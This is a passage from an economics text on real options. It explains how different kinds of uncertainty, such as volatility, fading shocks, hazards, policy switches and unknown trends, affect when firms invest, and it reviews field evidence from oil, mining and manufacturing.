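The expected wait is finite only if σ² is less than 2α. When σ² exceeds 2α, the firm may never invest, and Wong looks at the probability that it ever does, which is (V/V*)^(1 − 2α/σ²). With the payout rate fixed, higher volatility raises the threshold and lowers the average growth of ln V, so the expected wait lengthens, or the chance of ever investing falls.

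For the same project, however, higher volatility can increase both the expected wait and the chance of investing soon. Suppose r is 4%, the trend and the payout rate are both 2%, and V is again 0.8. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.15 roughly doubles the expected wait, from 74 years to 146, but it also raises the chance of investing within ten years from 0.2% to 1.2%. Higher volatility spreads out the possible investment dates, so more fall early and more fall very late, and the very late ones dominate the average. Anyone claiming that uncertainty delays investment therefore has to specify the period and how close the project is to its threshold.

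### What "other things equal" holds fixed

The proof that V* rises with σ holds the interest rate, the payout rate, the cost and the project's current value fixed. For a risk-neutral firm, r = α + δ, so the trend α is fixed too. These assumptions are harmless if the additional risk is specific to the project, since investors can spread such risk across many holdings and need no compensation for it. They are harder to defend when the project's value rises and falls with the wider economy.

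The capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of expected returns, implies that investors demand a higher return on an asset that moves with the market. That required return is r + kσ, where k combines the price of market risk with the project's correlation to the market. It also equals the trend α plus the payout rate δ, so δ = r + kσ − α. If σ rises, δ or α must rise too.

Pindyck holds δ fixed, so the project's value must grow faster to compensate investors, and concludes that the threshold rises whether or not the risk is correlated with the market. Wong holds α fixed, so the payout rate rises with σ. Waiting then means forgoing a larger payout, which pushes the threshold down. When σ is small, this effect outweighs the gain from volatility, because it grows in proportion to σ while the gain depends on σ². The threshold therefore falls at first and rises later as σ increases. For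 a project that tends to move against the market, k is negative, and both effects raise the threshold.

Wong's numerical example takes r = 10% and k = 0.28, with a cost of 1 and a project that is worth only 0.1 today. For a trend of 5%, the formulas give these results:

| Volatility σ | Threshold V* | Expected wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 1.61 | 57 |
| 0.13 | 1.47 | 65 |
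| 0.20 | 1.51 | 90 |
| 0.30 | 1.62 | 557 |

The threshold is lowest at a volatility of about 0.13 and returns to its riskless level of 2 only when volatility reaches 0.56. In this example, a firm with an ordinary amount of volatility should therefore accept a lower project value than a firm with none. The expected wait is shortest at a much lower volatility, 0.051, and rises beyond that. Wong finds that this turning point is 0.08 when the trend is 7% and 0.027 when it is 3%, so uncertainty shortens the wait over a wider range for fast-growing projects. All three turning points are far below the volatility of 0.2 or 0.3 that Pindyck considers conservative for many projects, and the shortest wait in the table is only three years less than the riskless one. Wong's result is a sound objection to the claim that volatility always raises the threshold, but it gives little reason to expect uncertainty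 to make firms invest much sooner.

### When volatility changes what the project is worth

A higher required return also reduces what a given stream of income is worth today. The usual comparison rules this out by keeping V fixed. Berg, Mölls and Willershausen (2009), in *(Real-)Options, Uncertainty and Comparative Statics*, instead hold the current cash flow fixed and calculate the project's value from it:

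V = cash flow / (r + kσ − α).

Suppose a project costs 1 and would bring in 0.08 a year with no trend, and that r = 4% and k = 0.1. At σ = 0.2, the required return is 6% and the project's value, V, is 1.33. At σ = 0.3, the required return is 7% and V drops to 1.14. The threshold rises from 1.58 to 1.92, so the project is much further below it. The value of the right to invest falls from 0.36 to 0.31. If V had stayed at 1.33, the value of the right would have risen to 0.43.

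The outcome depends on how attractive the project was initially. If the cash flow is 0.06 instead of 0.08, V falls from 1 to 0.86, but the right stays at about 0.17. Berg and colleagues find the same general pattern. An option on a project worth clearly more than its cost behaves much like the project itself and loses value with it. If the project is worth less than its cost, most of the option's value comes from the firm's freedom to decline, and volatility makes that freedom more valuable.

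Whether to hold V or the cash flow fixed depends on the comparison. A firm choosing between two new projects with the same market value can hold V fixed, because the riskier one must offer higher expected income to be worth as much. If an existing opportunity becomes riskier but its expected income does not rise, its value should fall. Berg and colleagues conclude that the familiar rule holds for new projects and for risk that investors can diversify away, but not in general for market risk added to an existing opportunity.

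They also discuss why a firm would want to learn if options gain value from uncertainty and learning reduces it. Their answer is that risk-averse investors will pay more for a project once some of its risk has gone. The widget factory suggests a simpler answer that also applies to a risk-neutral firm. The right to build was worth $386 because the firm would see the new price before deciding. If the firm could learn next year's price today, it would build at once on good news, for a gain of $800, and stay out on bad news. The right would then be worth $400. Volatility is valuable to an option holder because the holder can respond to news, so getting the news earlier makes the option worth more.

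### A nearby point of ruin

The upward curve of F depends on the firm losing little from a bad outcome. In the standard model, a firm whose project loses half its value continues to wait, and the project may recover. A project whose value reached zero could not recover, but geometric Brownian motion never reaches zero in finite time. However, McDonald and Siegel note that William Brock, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz found in *Notes on Stochastic Capital Theory* (1982) that greater variance can reduce the value of the option if the process has a lower level from which it cannot recover and the current value is close enough to that level.

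For a project worth 1, with an investment cost of 1, an interest rate of 4% and a trend of 3%, raising the volatility σ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the value of the right to invest from 0.51 to 0.60. If the project instead collapses for good when its value touches 0.9, the same increase in volatility lowers the value of the right from 0.28 to 0.16.

This opportunity is valuable mainly because the project is likely to grow, but the project must survive long enough to do so. If the firm never invested, the chance of V eventually falling to 0.9 would be 59% at σ = 0.1 and 95% at σ = 0.2. Near the point of ruin, F is concave, so a fall in V reduces F by more than an equal rise increases it. The firm therefore loses from fluctuations there, even though it is risk-neutral and has no obligation to invest.

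### Several sources of uncertainty

The σ in the formula is the volatility of the project's total value, which may depend on many changing conditions. Making one of them more volatile does not always increase σ. *Finite-Horizon Reversible Investment under Multi-Factor Dynamics* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm whose revenue depends on two indices of demand, such as the state of two markets. The indices complement each other and tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5.

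When the two indices are equal, a 1% change in either moves the combined demand measure by 0.4%. The variance of that measure is

0.16 × (σ₁² − σ₁σ₂ + σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the volatilities of the two indices and the negative term comes from their correlation. Let σ₁ be 0.2. If the second index did not fluctuate at all, the combined measure would have a volatility of 8.0%. At σ₂ = 0.1, this falls to 6.9%, the lowest possible. It is back to 8.0% at σ₂ = 0.2, and reaches 13.9% at σ₂ = 0.4. A moderately volatile second market partly offsets the first one, but a very volatile market adds more risk than it offsets.

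The effect also depends on the current state. When the second index is more than two and a half times the first, demand in the first market limits revenue, and the second matters mainly as an offset. Raising σ₂ from 0.1 to 0.4 then lowers the combined variance by at most 17% over the range Jeon and colleagues plot, and the region in which the firm prefers to wait does not noticeably change. When demand in the second market limits revenue instead, the same change can increase the variance more than tenfold, and the waiting region becomes visibly wider.

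Their firm can resell capacity for 85% of its cost and plans over five years, so these figures do not apply to the permanent, irreversible investment of the standard model. A change in σ₂ also alters the expected growth of the combined measure, and that growth has a separate effect on the investment decision. But the variance formula does not depend on resale or the planning horizon. To predict how a more volatile market, price or technology will affect the threshold, a firm needs to know how that factor moves with the others that determine the project's value.

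## Which kinds of change act like volatility

In the standard model, a single number, σ, represents everything unpredictable about a project, and a larger σ raises the investment threshold V*. But σ does not describe every change a firm can face. A price may rise and then fall back, a rival may take the market, a legislature may rewrite the tax code, or the firm may not know how fast its market is growing. Whether such a change favours waiting depends largely on how long its effects last and how the firm finds out about it.

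### Predictable growth and permanent shocks

A firm may have good reason to wait even when it faces no uncertainty. Suppose a project's value V is certain to grow at a rate α and the firm discounts at a rate ρ. Investing after T years is worth

(V·e^(αT) − I) × e^(−ρT)

today. Each further year of delay costs the firm a fraction ρ − α of the project's value and saves it a fraction ρ of the cost. These balance when the value reaches

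V* = ρI / (ρ − α).

The formula applies when α is positive but less than ρ. When the value is constant or falling, the firm should invest immediately if V exceeds I and never invest otherwise.

With ρ = 4% and α = 2%, a project that is worth exactly its cost of 1 today reaches the threshold of 2 in 35 years, and the right to invest is worth 0.25. The threshold and the value of the right are the same as in the worked example of the standard model, which had no growth and 20% volatility.

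The two cases differ if the firm has to choose its investment date today. With certain growth, it can commit now to investing in 35 years and lose nothing. With volatility and no growth, committing to any fixed date is worth zero, because the project's expected value on that date still equals its cost. The whole 0.25 comes from the firm's ability to respond to changes in V. Predictable growth therefore makes delay valuable without making flexibility valuable.

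Flexibility is valuable in the standard model partly because shocks are permanent, so what the firm learns while it waits matters for the project's entire life.

### Shocks that fade

Many prices tend to return to a long-run average, a pattern called mean reversion. High copper prices encourage new mines, for example, and the extra supply brings the price down again. The widget factory shows how much this can matter. It cost $800, the price was $100, and next year's price of $150 or $50 would last forever. Suppose instead that only a fraction φ of the gap from $100 survives each year, so that the price t years from now is

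100 ± 50φ^(t−1).

The expected price is still $100 in every year, so building today is still worth $300. A firm that waits and gets the high price builds next year. If it gets the low price, it holds off until the price recovers to $72.73, which is the present value of a year's interest on $800. Compared with building now, waiting gains

−27.27 + ½ × Σ (50φ^(t−1) − 27.27) / 1.1^t,

where the sum covers the years in which the term in brackets is positive. The 27.27 outside the sum is the cost of the first year's delay.

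| Share of the gap that survives each year | Time for half the gap to disappear | Gain from waiting over building now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | never | $86 |
| 95% | 14 years | $18 |
| 90% | 7 years | $1 |
| 80% | 3 years | −$10 |

Next year's price is equally uncertain in every row. But if the gap closes by much more than 10% a year, the firm should build at once, because even bad news would soon stop mattering. Measuring only the year-to-year variation in prices would miss this difference.

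The same effect appears in the value of a project, where how long a change lasts (its persistence) matters as much as its size. If profits rise by $1 a year permanently and the firm discounts at a rate ρ of 4%, the project's value V rises by $25. If the increase fades at a rate κ, it adds only 1/(ρ + κ), which is $4 when κ is 21% a year. A given amount of volatility in profits then produces less than a sixth as much volatility in V as it would if the changes were permanent.

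Mean reversion also makes part of the future predictable. When a shock has temporarily lowered the price, the firm can expect it to rise, which favours waiting, as any predictable growth does. A temporarily high price gives the firm a reason to invest sooner, because if it waits it loses income it may not be able to earn later.

### A hazard that destroys the opportunity

An innovator who delays a launch may find that someone else has introduced a better or cheaper product. McDonald and Siegel model this as a hazard λ, a constant rate at which V may suddenly fall to zero and make the right to invest worthless. The chance that the opportunity survives for t years is e^(−λt). A payoff received at that time is therefore worth e^(−ρt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(ρ+λ)t) times its face value, so the hazard simply adds to the discount rate. The quadratic for β becomes

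½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − (ρ + λ) = 0.

Here α is the trend as long as the event has not happened. With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.04 and no trend, the results for a project costing 1 are:

| Hazard λ | β | Threshold V* | Value of the right at V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.16 | 1.86 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 2.56 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.16 | 3.70 | 1.37 | 0.12 |

A hazard of 4% a year lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.64, but the firm is still less likely to invest. Starting from V = 1, its chance of ever reaching the threshold falls from 50% to 37%, because the opportunity may disappear first. If the firm had kept its threshold at 2.00, the chance would have fallen to 25%.

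McDonald and Siegel also consider rivals who enter gradually, which they represent as a negative trend in the project's value. A gradual loss can be a stronger reason to invest early than the risk of a sudden one. A steady decline of 4% a year lowers the threshold to 1.39, compared with 1.64 for a 4% hazard, although the expected loss of project value is the same. This is because the value of the right to invest changes by β times as much as the project's value in percentage terms. A 4% decline in V therefore reduces the right's value by more than 4%, while a 4% chance of losing everything reduces it by exactly 4%.

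The hazard lowers the threshold only if the trend stays the same. McDonald and Siegel point out that Robert Merton had found the opposite effect for options on a company's shares, where a risk that the company will collapse makes the options more valuable. Shareholders require compensation for that risk, so the share price must rise faster while the company survives. If the project's trend rises by λ for the same reason, a 4% hazard raises the threshold to 2.78.

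It also matters whether the event harms a firm that has already invested. In the model of Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda, in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, a monopolist can launch a product whose profits grow at a rate α until some unknown date and then shrink at the same rate. If the launch costs K, the interest rate is r and the hazard of a downturn is λ, their entry condition requires a current profit of

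K × (r + λ)(r + α) / (r + α + λ).

For a cost of 100, an interest rate of 5% and growth of 3%, this requirement is 5 a year if the market never turns and 6.67 if the hazard is 10%. A higher hazard raises it further, though never above 8. As in Bernanke's bad news principle, the firm's worry here is launching just before the downturn, when it would have been better off keeping its money.

Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda also find that greater uncertainty about the date of the downturn can hasten investment and make the opportunity less valuable. Suppose the hazard is a constant 10% a year, so the expected date is ten years away. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 30% or 6%, the expected date is the same but more uncertain. The overall hazard then starts at 18% and falls to 8% after ten years without a downturn, because a market that has lasted so long probably has the lower hazard.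 With this added uncertainty, a firm that could earn 6 today should launch after 4.3 years instead of 3.5, and one that could earn only 4.9 should launch after 9.5 years instead of 10.3, provided the downturn has not come. The first launch is delayed and the second is advanced because the added uncertainty raises the hazard at first and lowers it later.

### Policies and regimes that switch

A tax rate usually stays the same for years and then changes abruptly. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1994) argues that this makes tax uncertainty different from price uncertainty. In its model, price uncertainty raises the return a firm requires and slows investment, while uncertainty about tax jumps does the opposite. The journal version (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) attributes this to firms expecting a switch, which reduces their gain from delay, and reports that firms can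 invest sooner as tax policy becomes more uncertain.

By contrast, Stokey (2016) proves in *Wait and see investment options under policy uncertainty* that when a tax change is still to come, uncertainty about the new policy necessarily leads to delay in her model. The result also holds when the date of the change is random, provided the change is likely enough to come soon.

A small example shows how a policy change can work in either direction. Suppose an investment has an NPV of 15 with a tax credit and 5 without it, and the interest rate is 4%. If the credit is available but may be repealed, waiting puts 10 at risk and gains nothing, so the firm should invest now. If there is no credit yet but one may arrive at a rate q a year, waiting for it is worth

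15 × q / (0.04 + q).

This exceeds 5 when q is above 2% a year, so the firm should wait. Suppose instead that the new policy could be good or bad, changing the NPV from 5 to either 15 or −5 with equal probability. The firm would invest only after good news, so waiting is worth half as much as before and is the better choice when q is above 8%. A change with an average effect of zero can justify delay, but only if the firm expects to learn about it reasonably soon.

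Policy is one example of a regime, a set of conditions that lasts for a while and is then replaced by another. Guo, Miao and Morellec, in *Irreversible Investment with Regime Shifts*, observe that real-options models usually assume that a firm's growth prospects never vary. In their model, both the growth rate and the volatility shift between regimes at random times. The firm therefore needs a threshold for each regime, and each threshold must allow for the chance of a switch. The firm may then invest because a new regime has lowered the threshold, even if its current revenue has not changed.

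### How the speed of switching affects waiting

Suppose a project costs 60 and pays 15 per step in a good state or 5 per step in a bad state. The first payment comes in the step when the firm builds. At the end of each step, the state changes with probability q, called the switching rate. The firm sees the current state before deciding whether to build, and its discount factor is 0.9. The project is now in the bad state.

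Let G and B be the value of a finished project in the good and bad states. Each is equal to this step's payment plus the discounted expected value at the next step:

G = 15 + 0.9 × [(1 − q)G + qB]

B = 5 + 0.9 × [(1 − q)B + qG].

Adding the two equations gives G + B = 200, and subtracting them gives G − B = 10/(0.1 + 1.8q). Therefore

G = 100 + 5/(0.1 + 1.8q) and B = 100 − 5/(0.1 + 1.8q).

Building now is worth B − 60. If the firm waits for the good state and then builds, the opportunity is worth

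W = [0.9q / (0.1 + 0.9q)] × (G − 60).

The fraction is the expected discount factor for the moment the state turns good. The firm should build as soon as that happens, because the project pays 15 a step while postponing the cost of 60 saves only 6. The value of waiting is W minus the larger of B − 60 and zero.

| Switching rate q | G | B | Build now | Wait for the good state | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
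| 0 | 150.0 | 50.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 142.4 | 57.6 | −2.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.02 | 136.8 | 63.2 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.05 | 126.3 | 73.7 | 13.7 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 117.9 | 82.1 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 105.0 | 95.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 1.8 |

As the switching rate increases, the value of waiting rises quickly, peaks at 8.9 at a rate of about 0.014, and then falls. If the state never changes, the project stays bad and the firm has nothing to wait for. When switching is rare, the project is still not worth building in the bad state, so the alternative to waiting is to give up. In that case, more frequent switching makes waiting more valuable because the good state arrives sooner.

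Once q exceeds 0.014, the project is worth building even in the bad state, and the firm is choosing between building now and building later. Each step of waiting in the bad state saves 6 on the cost and loses a payment of 5, for a net gain of 1. The expected discounted total of these gains is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9q),

which falls as q rises because the bad state ends sooner. Faster switching also narrows the gap between G and B, from 100 at q = 0 to 10 at q = 0.5. The news arrives sooner but makes less difference, because it does not last as long.

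The payments are equally variable in every row where switching occurs, because in the long run the project spends half its time in each state and its payments have a standard deviation of 5 per step. The rows differ in how long each state tends to last. The correlation between payments in consecutive steps is 1 − 2q, so it is 0.98 at q = 0.01 and zero at q = 0.5. An environment that changes more often can therefore give a firm less reason to wait.

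Whether the firm should wait also depends on the current state and on how bad it is. In the good state, the firm should build immediately at any switching rate. If the bad state paid 7 instead of 5, the firm should build in that state too, since each step of delay would lose 7 to save 6. As with the widget factory, waiting is worthwhile only if the firm learns something from it. If the firm could not see the state and thought both states equally likely, it should build at once, for an expected gain of 40.

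### A trend the firm has to infer

A firm investing in a new technology may not know the trend that the standard model takes as given, and can learn it only by watching sales for a while. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (Gierens and Neumann, 2025) studies a project whose profits grow at one of two possible rates. The firm uses current profits to update the probability π that the true rate is the higher one.

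They prove that the profit level at which the firm should invest falls as π rises. In some of their examples, the discount rate is 5%, the higher growth rate is 3% and the investment costs 100. If the lower growth rate is zero and volatility is 20%, a firm certain of the lower rate should invest when profits reach 9.32 a year, and a firm certain of the higher rate should invest at 7.70. If the two rates are equally likely, the firm should require at least 8.62, according to a lower bound that Gierens and Neumann derive. A firm certain that growth is 1.5%, the average of the two rates, should invest at 8.42. Uncertainty about the trend therefore raises the profit level the firm should require in this example.

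In *Investment timing under incomplete information*, Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) find that the investment boundary never falls as the firm's belief rises. This is consistent with Gierens and Neumann's apparently opposite result because the first boundary is the value of the project, which the firm observes directly, while Gierens and Neumann use current profits. At 3% growth, profits of 7.70 make the project worth 385, while at zero growth, profits of 9.32 make it worth only 186. A firm that expects faster growth thus invests at a lower profit but a higher project value.

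Décamps and colleagues show that a decision-maker is always better off with an uncertain trend than with a known trend equal to its average. Compounding may be one reason. A project that is equally likely to grow at 0% or 3% a year will, on average, be 2.7 times its present size in fifty years, compared with 2.1 times for a project certain to grow at 1.5%. The decision-maker can also adjust its plans as it learns which rate is correct.

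They also find that higher volatility does not always make the right to invest more valuable. Villeneuve, Mariotti and Décamps (2009) later reported a mistake in the proof of one theorem in the journal version of the paper. The volatility result at least has a plausible mechanism. Higher volatility gives the firm more price movements to exploit, but it also makes the growth trend harder to detect. In Gierens and Neumann's model, the speed of learning depends on the difference between the two possible growth rates divided by the volatility. With rates of 0% and 3%, a firm that starts out thinking both are equally likely typically changes that probability by about 4 percentage points in a year when volatility is 20%, and by 15 points when it is 5%.

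In every numerical experiment that Gierens and Neumann ran, faster learning widened the range of profits at which waiting was best. Knowing the true growth rate from the outset would have been worth at most a single-digit percentage of the investment cost. It would have been worth even less when learning was fast, because the firm would soon have learned the rate by watching the market.

### Facts that only investment reveals

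A firm that can learn only by starting gains no information by waiting. A builder may discover the condition of the ground only by digging, and a research programme may have to begin before anyone can tell how difficult the problem is. Pindyck analysed this kind of uncertainty in projects whose cost becomes clear only as work proceeds, where it encourages the firm to start.

Suppose a finished tunnel will be worth 100. The first stage costs 10 and reveals whether the second will cost 50 or 130, with equal odds. The expected total cost is 100, so a firm that had to commit to both stages would expect to gain nothing. A firm that can stop after the first stage expects

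−10 + ½ × (100 − 50) = 15.

If the second stage could instead cost 30 or 150, its average cost would be the same, but starting would be worth 25. Greater uncertainty makes the first stage more attractive because the firm can abandon the project if the news is bad. Waiting would only postpone this gain. The argument applies only to projects with stages, because a firm that must pay the entire cost at once can't act on what it learns.

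*Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026) applies a similar idea to buying a company. An investor watches the company from outside and can buy it in several equal stakes. Each purchase lets the investor see some of the company's past records, which may reveal staff problems or valuable know-how that its published accounts omit. The investor then revises the probability that the company is good before deciding whether to buy more.

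For example, suppose each stake gains 10 if the company is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and the investor thinks there is a 45% chance that it is good. One stake alone has an expected loss of 1. But if buying it would reveal the truth, the investor could buy a second stake only if the company is good, which adds an expected 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. Buying the first stake is then worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The records in Tolonen-Weckström's model are only partly informative, but he proves that seeing them does not lower the average value of the remaining opportunities. The last purchase has no such benefit because no decisions remain after it.

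The investor in this model can also learn by watching without buying, so the same uncertainty gives reasons both to wait and to buy. Which reason is stronger depends on how quickly information arrives without a purchase and how much a purchase would add to it.

### Unknown probabilities

All these cases assume the firm can assign a probability to each outcome. When it cannot, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty. One cautious response is to consider a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the least favourable ones.

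In the earlier example, a project's profits may grow at 0% or 3% a year. A firm that has no idea how likely each rate is may plan for zero growth. It will then invest when profits reach 9.32, compared with 7.70 if it were certain of 3% growth. Higher volatility would also raise this threshold, but it would make the right to invest more valuable, whereas planning for zero growth makes it less valuable. At current profits of 5, the right is worth 23 under zero growth and 159 under 3% growth. The cautious firm waits because the project looks worse, whether or not it expects to learn anything.

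If the firm can observe the project's market value directly, the effect on timing reverses. Assuming slower growth then lowers the threshold from 385 to 186, because the firm sees less benefit in waiting for a higher value. Unknown probabilities can therefore either delay or hasten investment, even when the firm always assumes the worst.

### The kinds of change compared

| Kind of change | Effect on waiting | Reason |
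|---|---|---|
| Predictable growth | Encourages delay, up to V* = ρI/(ρ − α) | The project becomes more valuable and the firm pays later |
| Permanent shocks | Raise the threshold when other conditions stay the same | News remains relevant for the whole life of the project |
| Shocks that fade | Usually encourage less delay than permanent shocks, and may give no reason to wait | Bad news soon ceases to matter, though a temporarily low price favours waiting for recovery |
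| Hazard to the opportunity | Lowers the threshold if V and its trend stay the same | The opportunity may disappear while the firm waits |
| Regime switches and policy jumps | Encourage delay or haste; in the two-state example, waiting is most valuable at a low but positive switching rate | The current state may be worth waiting out or worth using while it lasts |
| Unknown trend, learned by watching | Encourages more waiting when learning is faster | The firm can discover the trend before committing |
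| Facts learned only by investing | Encourage starting if the firm can stop or expand later | Waiting does not reveal them |
| Unknown probabilities | May encourage delay or haste | Assuming the worst lowers both the value of the project and the benefit of waiting for growth |

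## Evidence from firms and experiments

Real-options models describe what a firm should do, and economists have tested whether managers do it. The tests that most closely match the models' assumptions come from oil, gas and mining, where a company owns the right to drill or dig when it chooses, cannot recover most of the money it spends, and sells its output at a public price.

The theory makes three claims, about the value of the right to invest, the threshold for using it, and the timing of investment. Outsiders can observe timing but must infer thresholds from the dates and prices at which firms act. Evidence on value comes from the prices of assets that contain an option. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, cite Quigg (1993), who found that the option to wait before developing land helps explain real estate prices, and Paddock, Siegel and Smith (1988), who compared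 the model's valuations of offshore petroleum leases with companies' actual bids. Such comparisons can show that buyers pay for the right to wait, but showing that they pay more when volatility is higher would also require volatility to vary.

### Separating uncertainty from bad news

Uncertainty tends to rise when prospects worsen, so a fall in investment may reflect the worse prospects rather than the uncertainty. Suppose, in the standard model's worked example, that a slump raises volatility from 0.2 to 0.3 and cuts the project's value from 2.2 times its cost to 1.9 times. The firm will wait, but it would have waited at the old volatility too, because the threshold for investing was then twice the cost. An economist who saw only that volatility rose and investment stopped would wrongly blame uncertainty.

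One solution is to measure the firm's prospects and hold them fixed, which is easiest when the firm sells a commodity with a published price. Even then, the economist needs records of individual projects. Elder (2024) argues that firm-level evidence is scarce because it is difficult to link particular investment decisions to uncertainty.

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D* (Stein and Stone, 2013) uses differences between industries instead. A high oil price hurts airlines and helps refiners, but both are sensitive to the price's volatility. Retailers are not particularly sensitive to the price or its volatility. When oil becomes cheaper and more volatile, refiners' prospects worsen and airlines' improve. If both cut investment relative to retailers, the lower price could not explain both cuts. The comparison could still mislead if volatile oil prices tended to coincide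 with another problem, such as a recession, that hit airlines and refiners harder than retailers.

### Oil wells in Texas

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) studied when companies drilled for oil in Texas. It measured uncertainty by implied volatility, the volatility traders expect, as inferred from the market prices of options. This measure is forward-looking, so it is closer to the theory's σ than a measure of past price movements is.

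Kellogg wanted the expected volatility of oil futures 18 months from delivery, but options that long-dated traded on only about 18 days a year. Kellogg instead used options with two to six months left to calculate the implied volatility of one-month futures, then converted it to an 18-month figure using the usual relation between short-term and long-term price movements. The one-month implied volatility averaged 30.8% over 1993–2003 and actual volatility averaged 31.1%, so traders' expectations were about right on average.

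In Kellogg's model, a company decides each month whether to drill each possible well. It knows the oil price, the daily cost of a rig, the current volatility and the amount of oil it expects per dollar of drilling cost. It drills if that expected yield is above a critical level, which corresponds to the threshold V* in the standard model. Kellogg calculates the critical yield by comparing the profit from drilling now with the value of waiting, then checks how well this yield predicts when companies drilled. The sample has 1,150 wells, which cost about $387,000 each to drill on average.

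The oil price and the rig cost enter the model separately from volatility, so a drop in drilling caused by cheap oil does not count as a response to uncertainty. One parameter measures the response to volatility, with zero meaning that companies ignored it and one meaning that they responded as the theory prescribes. Kellogg finds a response of about the prescribed size. He also finds that ignoring changes in volatility would have cost companies an economically significant amount, and that implied volatility explains their behaviour better than backward-looking measures do.

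Kellogg's study provides the most direct field support for the theory. It uses drilling dates to test when firms invest, and its model infers the threshold for drilling from that timing. The precision of the results depends partly on how well he can estimate the oil price trend that companies expected. When he allows for error in that estimate, the standard errors of estimates near one roughly triple. Even with good price data, it is hard to separate firms' response to uncertainty completely from their view of their prospects.

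### Closing and reopening gold mines

Waiting can also mean continuing to operate. The owner of a gold mine can close it when gold is cheap and reopen it later, at a cost each time. According to the theory, the owner should close the mine when the gold price falls to a low threshold and reopen it when the price rises to a higher one. Between the two thresholds, the owner should leave the mine as it is, whether open or closed.

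Higher volatility moves these thresholds further apart, because the owner wants to be more certain before paying either cost. It also makes extreme prices more likely, so the price could cross a threshold sooner. Moel and Tufano calculate that the first effect is larger in this case, so higher volatility should make open mines less likely to close and closed mines less likely to reopen.

"When Are Real Options Exercised?" tested real-options theory using data on 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. It measured uncertainty by the volatility of daily gold returns, usually over the year before a mine closed or reopened. It estimated the probability that a mine was open, given the mine's state the year before, the gold price and the mine's costs. With all variables at their averages, a mine that had been open the year before had a 91.5% chance of staying open. When volatility was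 one standard deviation higher, that chance rose to 94.0%, so the chance of closing fell by nearly a third, from 8.5% to 6.0%. A gold price $10 an ounce higher had a smaller effect, raising the chance of staying open to 92.8%.

The result for open mines was statistically significant at the 10% level or better in all but one version of the analysis. Closed mines were less likely to reopen when volatility was high, as predicted, but this result was not significant. The sample had only 10 reopenings for economic reasons, compared with 86 closings, so it was unlikely to settle whether volatility affects reopening.

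Moel and Tufano control for bad news by including the gold price in their analysis. But all 285 mines faced the same gold price, so the data provide little more independent information about volatility than ten years of one price series. This became a problem when they added nominal interest rates. The gold price then appeared to have no effect on closures, probably because it had moved closely with interest rates over the decade. The effect returned when they adjusted prices, costs and interest rates for inflation.

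Moel and Tufano's test distinguishes real options from a simpler rule. A manager who recalculated NPV every year and closed the mine whenever it was negative would ignore volatility. Moel and Tufano used data up to 1996 to predict which mines would be open in 1997, and their predictions were substantially worse when they left volatility out.

The slow response of gold mines to prices is weaker evidence. As gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. Few reopened when the price recovered. Real-options theory predicts this inertia, but a reluctance to lay off workers would also produce it. A mine was more likely to stay open if its owner had several mines, or if the owner's other mines had low costs. The location of those mines made no difference, so shared facilities were probably not the reason. Moel and Tufano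 suspect that profitable companies let weak mines continue for longer.

### Copper and natural gas

Studies of copper mining disagree. In *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, Harchaoui and Lasserre derived the value of the option to invest and the capacity a firm should choose, and compared these predictions with Canadian copper mines' decisions to invest in capacity. They rejected the NPV rule and found that the option model explained the size and timing of investments satisfactorily. This is mainly a test of the decision rule, since a firm can require more than a positive NPV without responding correctly to each change in volatility.

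Marmer and Slade (2018) also studied copper but reached a different conclusion. They estimated when mining companies decided to go ahead with a mine and the copper price that triggered the decision. Greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the price threshold for many of the mines.

This contradicts the usual prediction, though perhaps not the theory as a whole. If copper's risk moves with the wider economy, higher volatility can raise the return that investors require and make waiting more costly, as in Wong's model. Volatility can also affect the copper price at which investment is worthwhile differently from the mine value at which it is worthwhile. A mine that can close when copper is cheap gains more from high prices than it loses from low ones, so volatility can make it more valuable at the same copper price. This lowers the price threshold, although the effect may not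 outweigh the gain from waiting.

Natural gas drilling provides evidence on whether firms adjust their threshold in the right direction and whether they set it at the right level. *Real Option Exercise* (Decaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2020) uses data on individual drilling projects in North American shale. The data include projects that companies had not yet started, which matters because a sample of completed wells would leave out the firms that were still waiting. An earlier draft of the paper reports that drilling depended on gas-price volatility as the theory predicts, but that firms systematically drilled too early and lost substantial option value.

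Decaire and colleagues also find that other companies' drilling decisions explain a firm's behaviour as well as volatility does. A neighbour's well may reveal something about the gas underground, which gives a firm a reason to wait unrelated to price volatility. Neighbouring firms might also drill at the same time because they all received the same good news, so the researchers look for local changes that affected only the peers' projects. Peer influence would be harder to see in Kellogg's data, because his wells were in fields with a single operator.

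### Weaker responses to demand

Most firms do not sell a single commodity, and outsiders cannot list the projects they might undertake. Bloom, Van Reenen and Bond (2006), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, therefore tested a less direct prediction. If uncertainty raises investment thresholds, a given increase in demand should push fewer projects over them, so firms should respond more cautiously.

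Bloom and colleagues found that, in a panel of manufacturing firms, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved the first-year investment response to a demand shock. An earlier version of the paper, *Uncertainty and Company Investment Dynamics*, used publicly traded UK companies and measured uncertainty by the volatility of a company's share returns and demand by its sales growth. Bloom and colleagues also simulated firms that followed a real-options model and found the same pattern.

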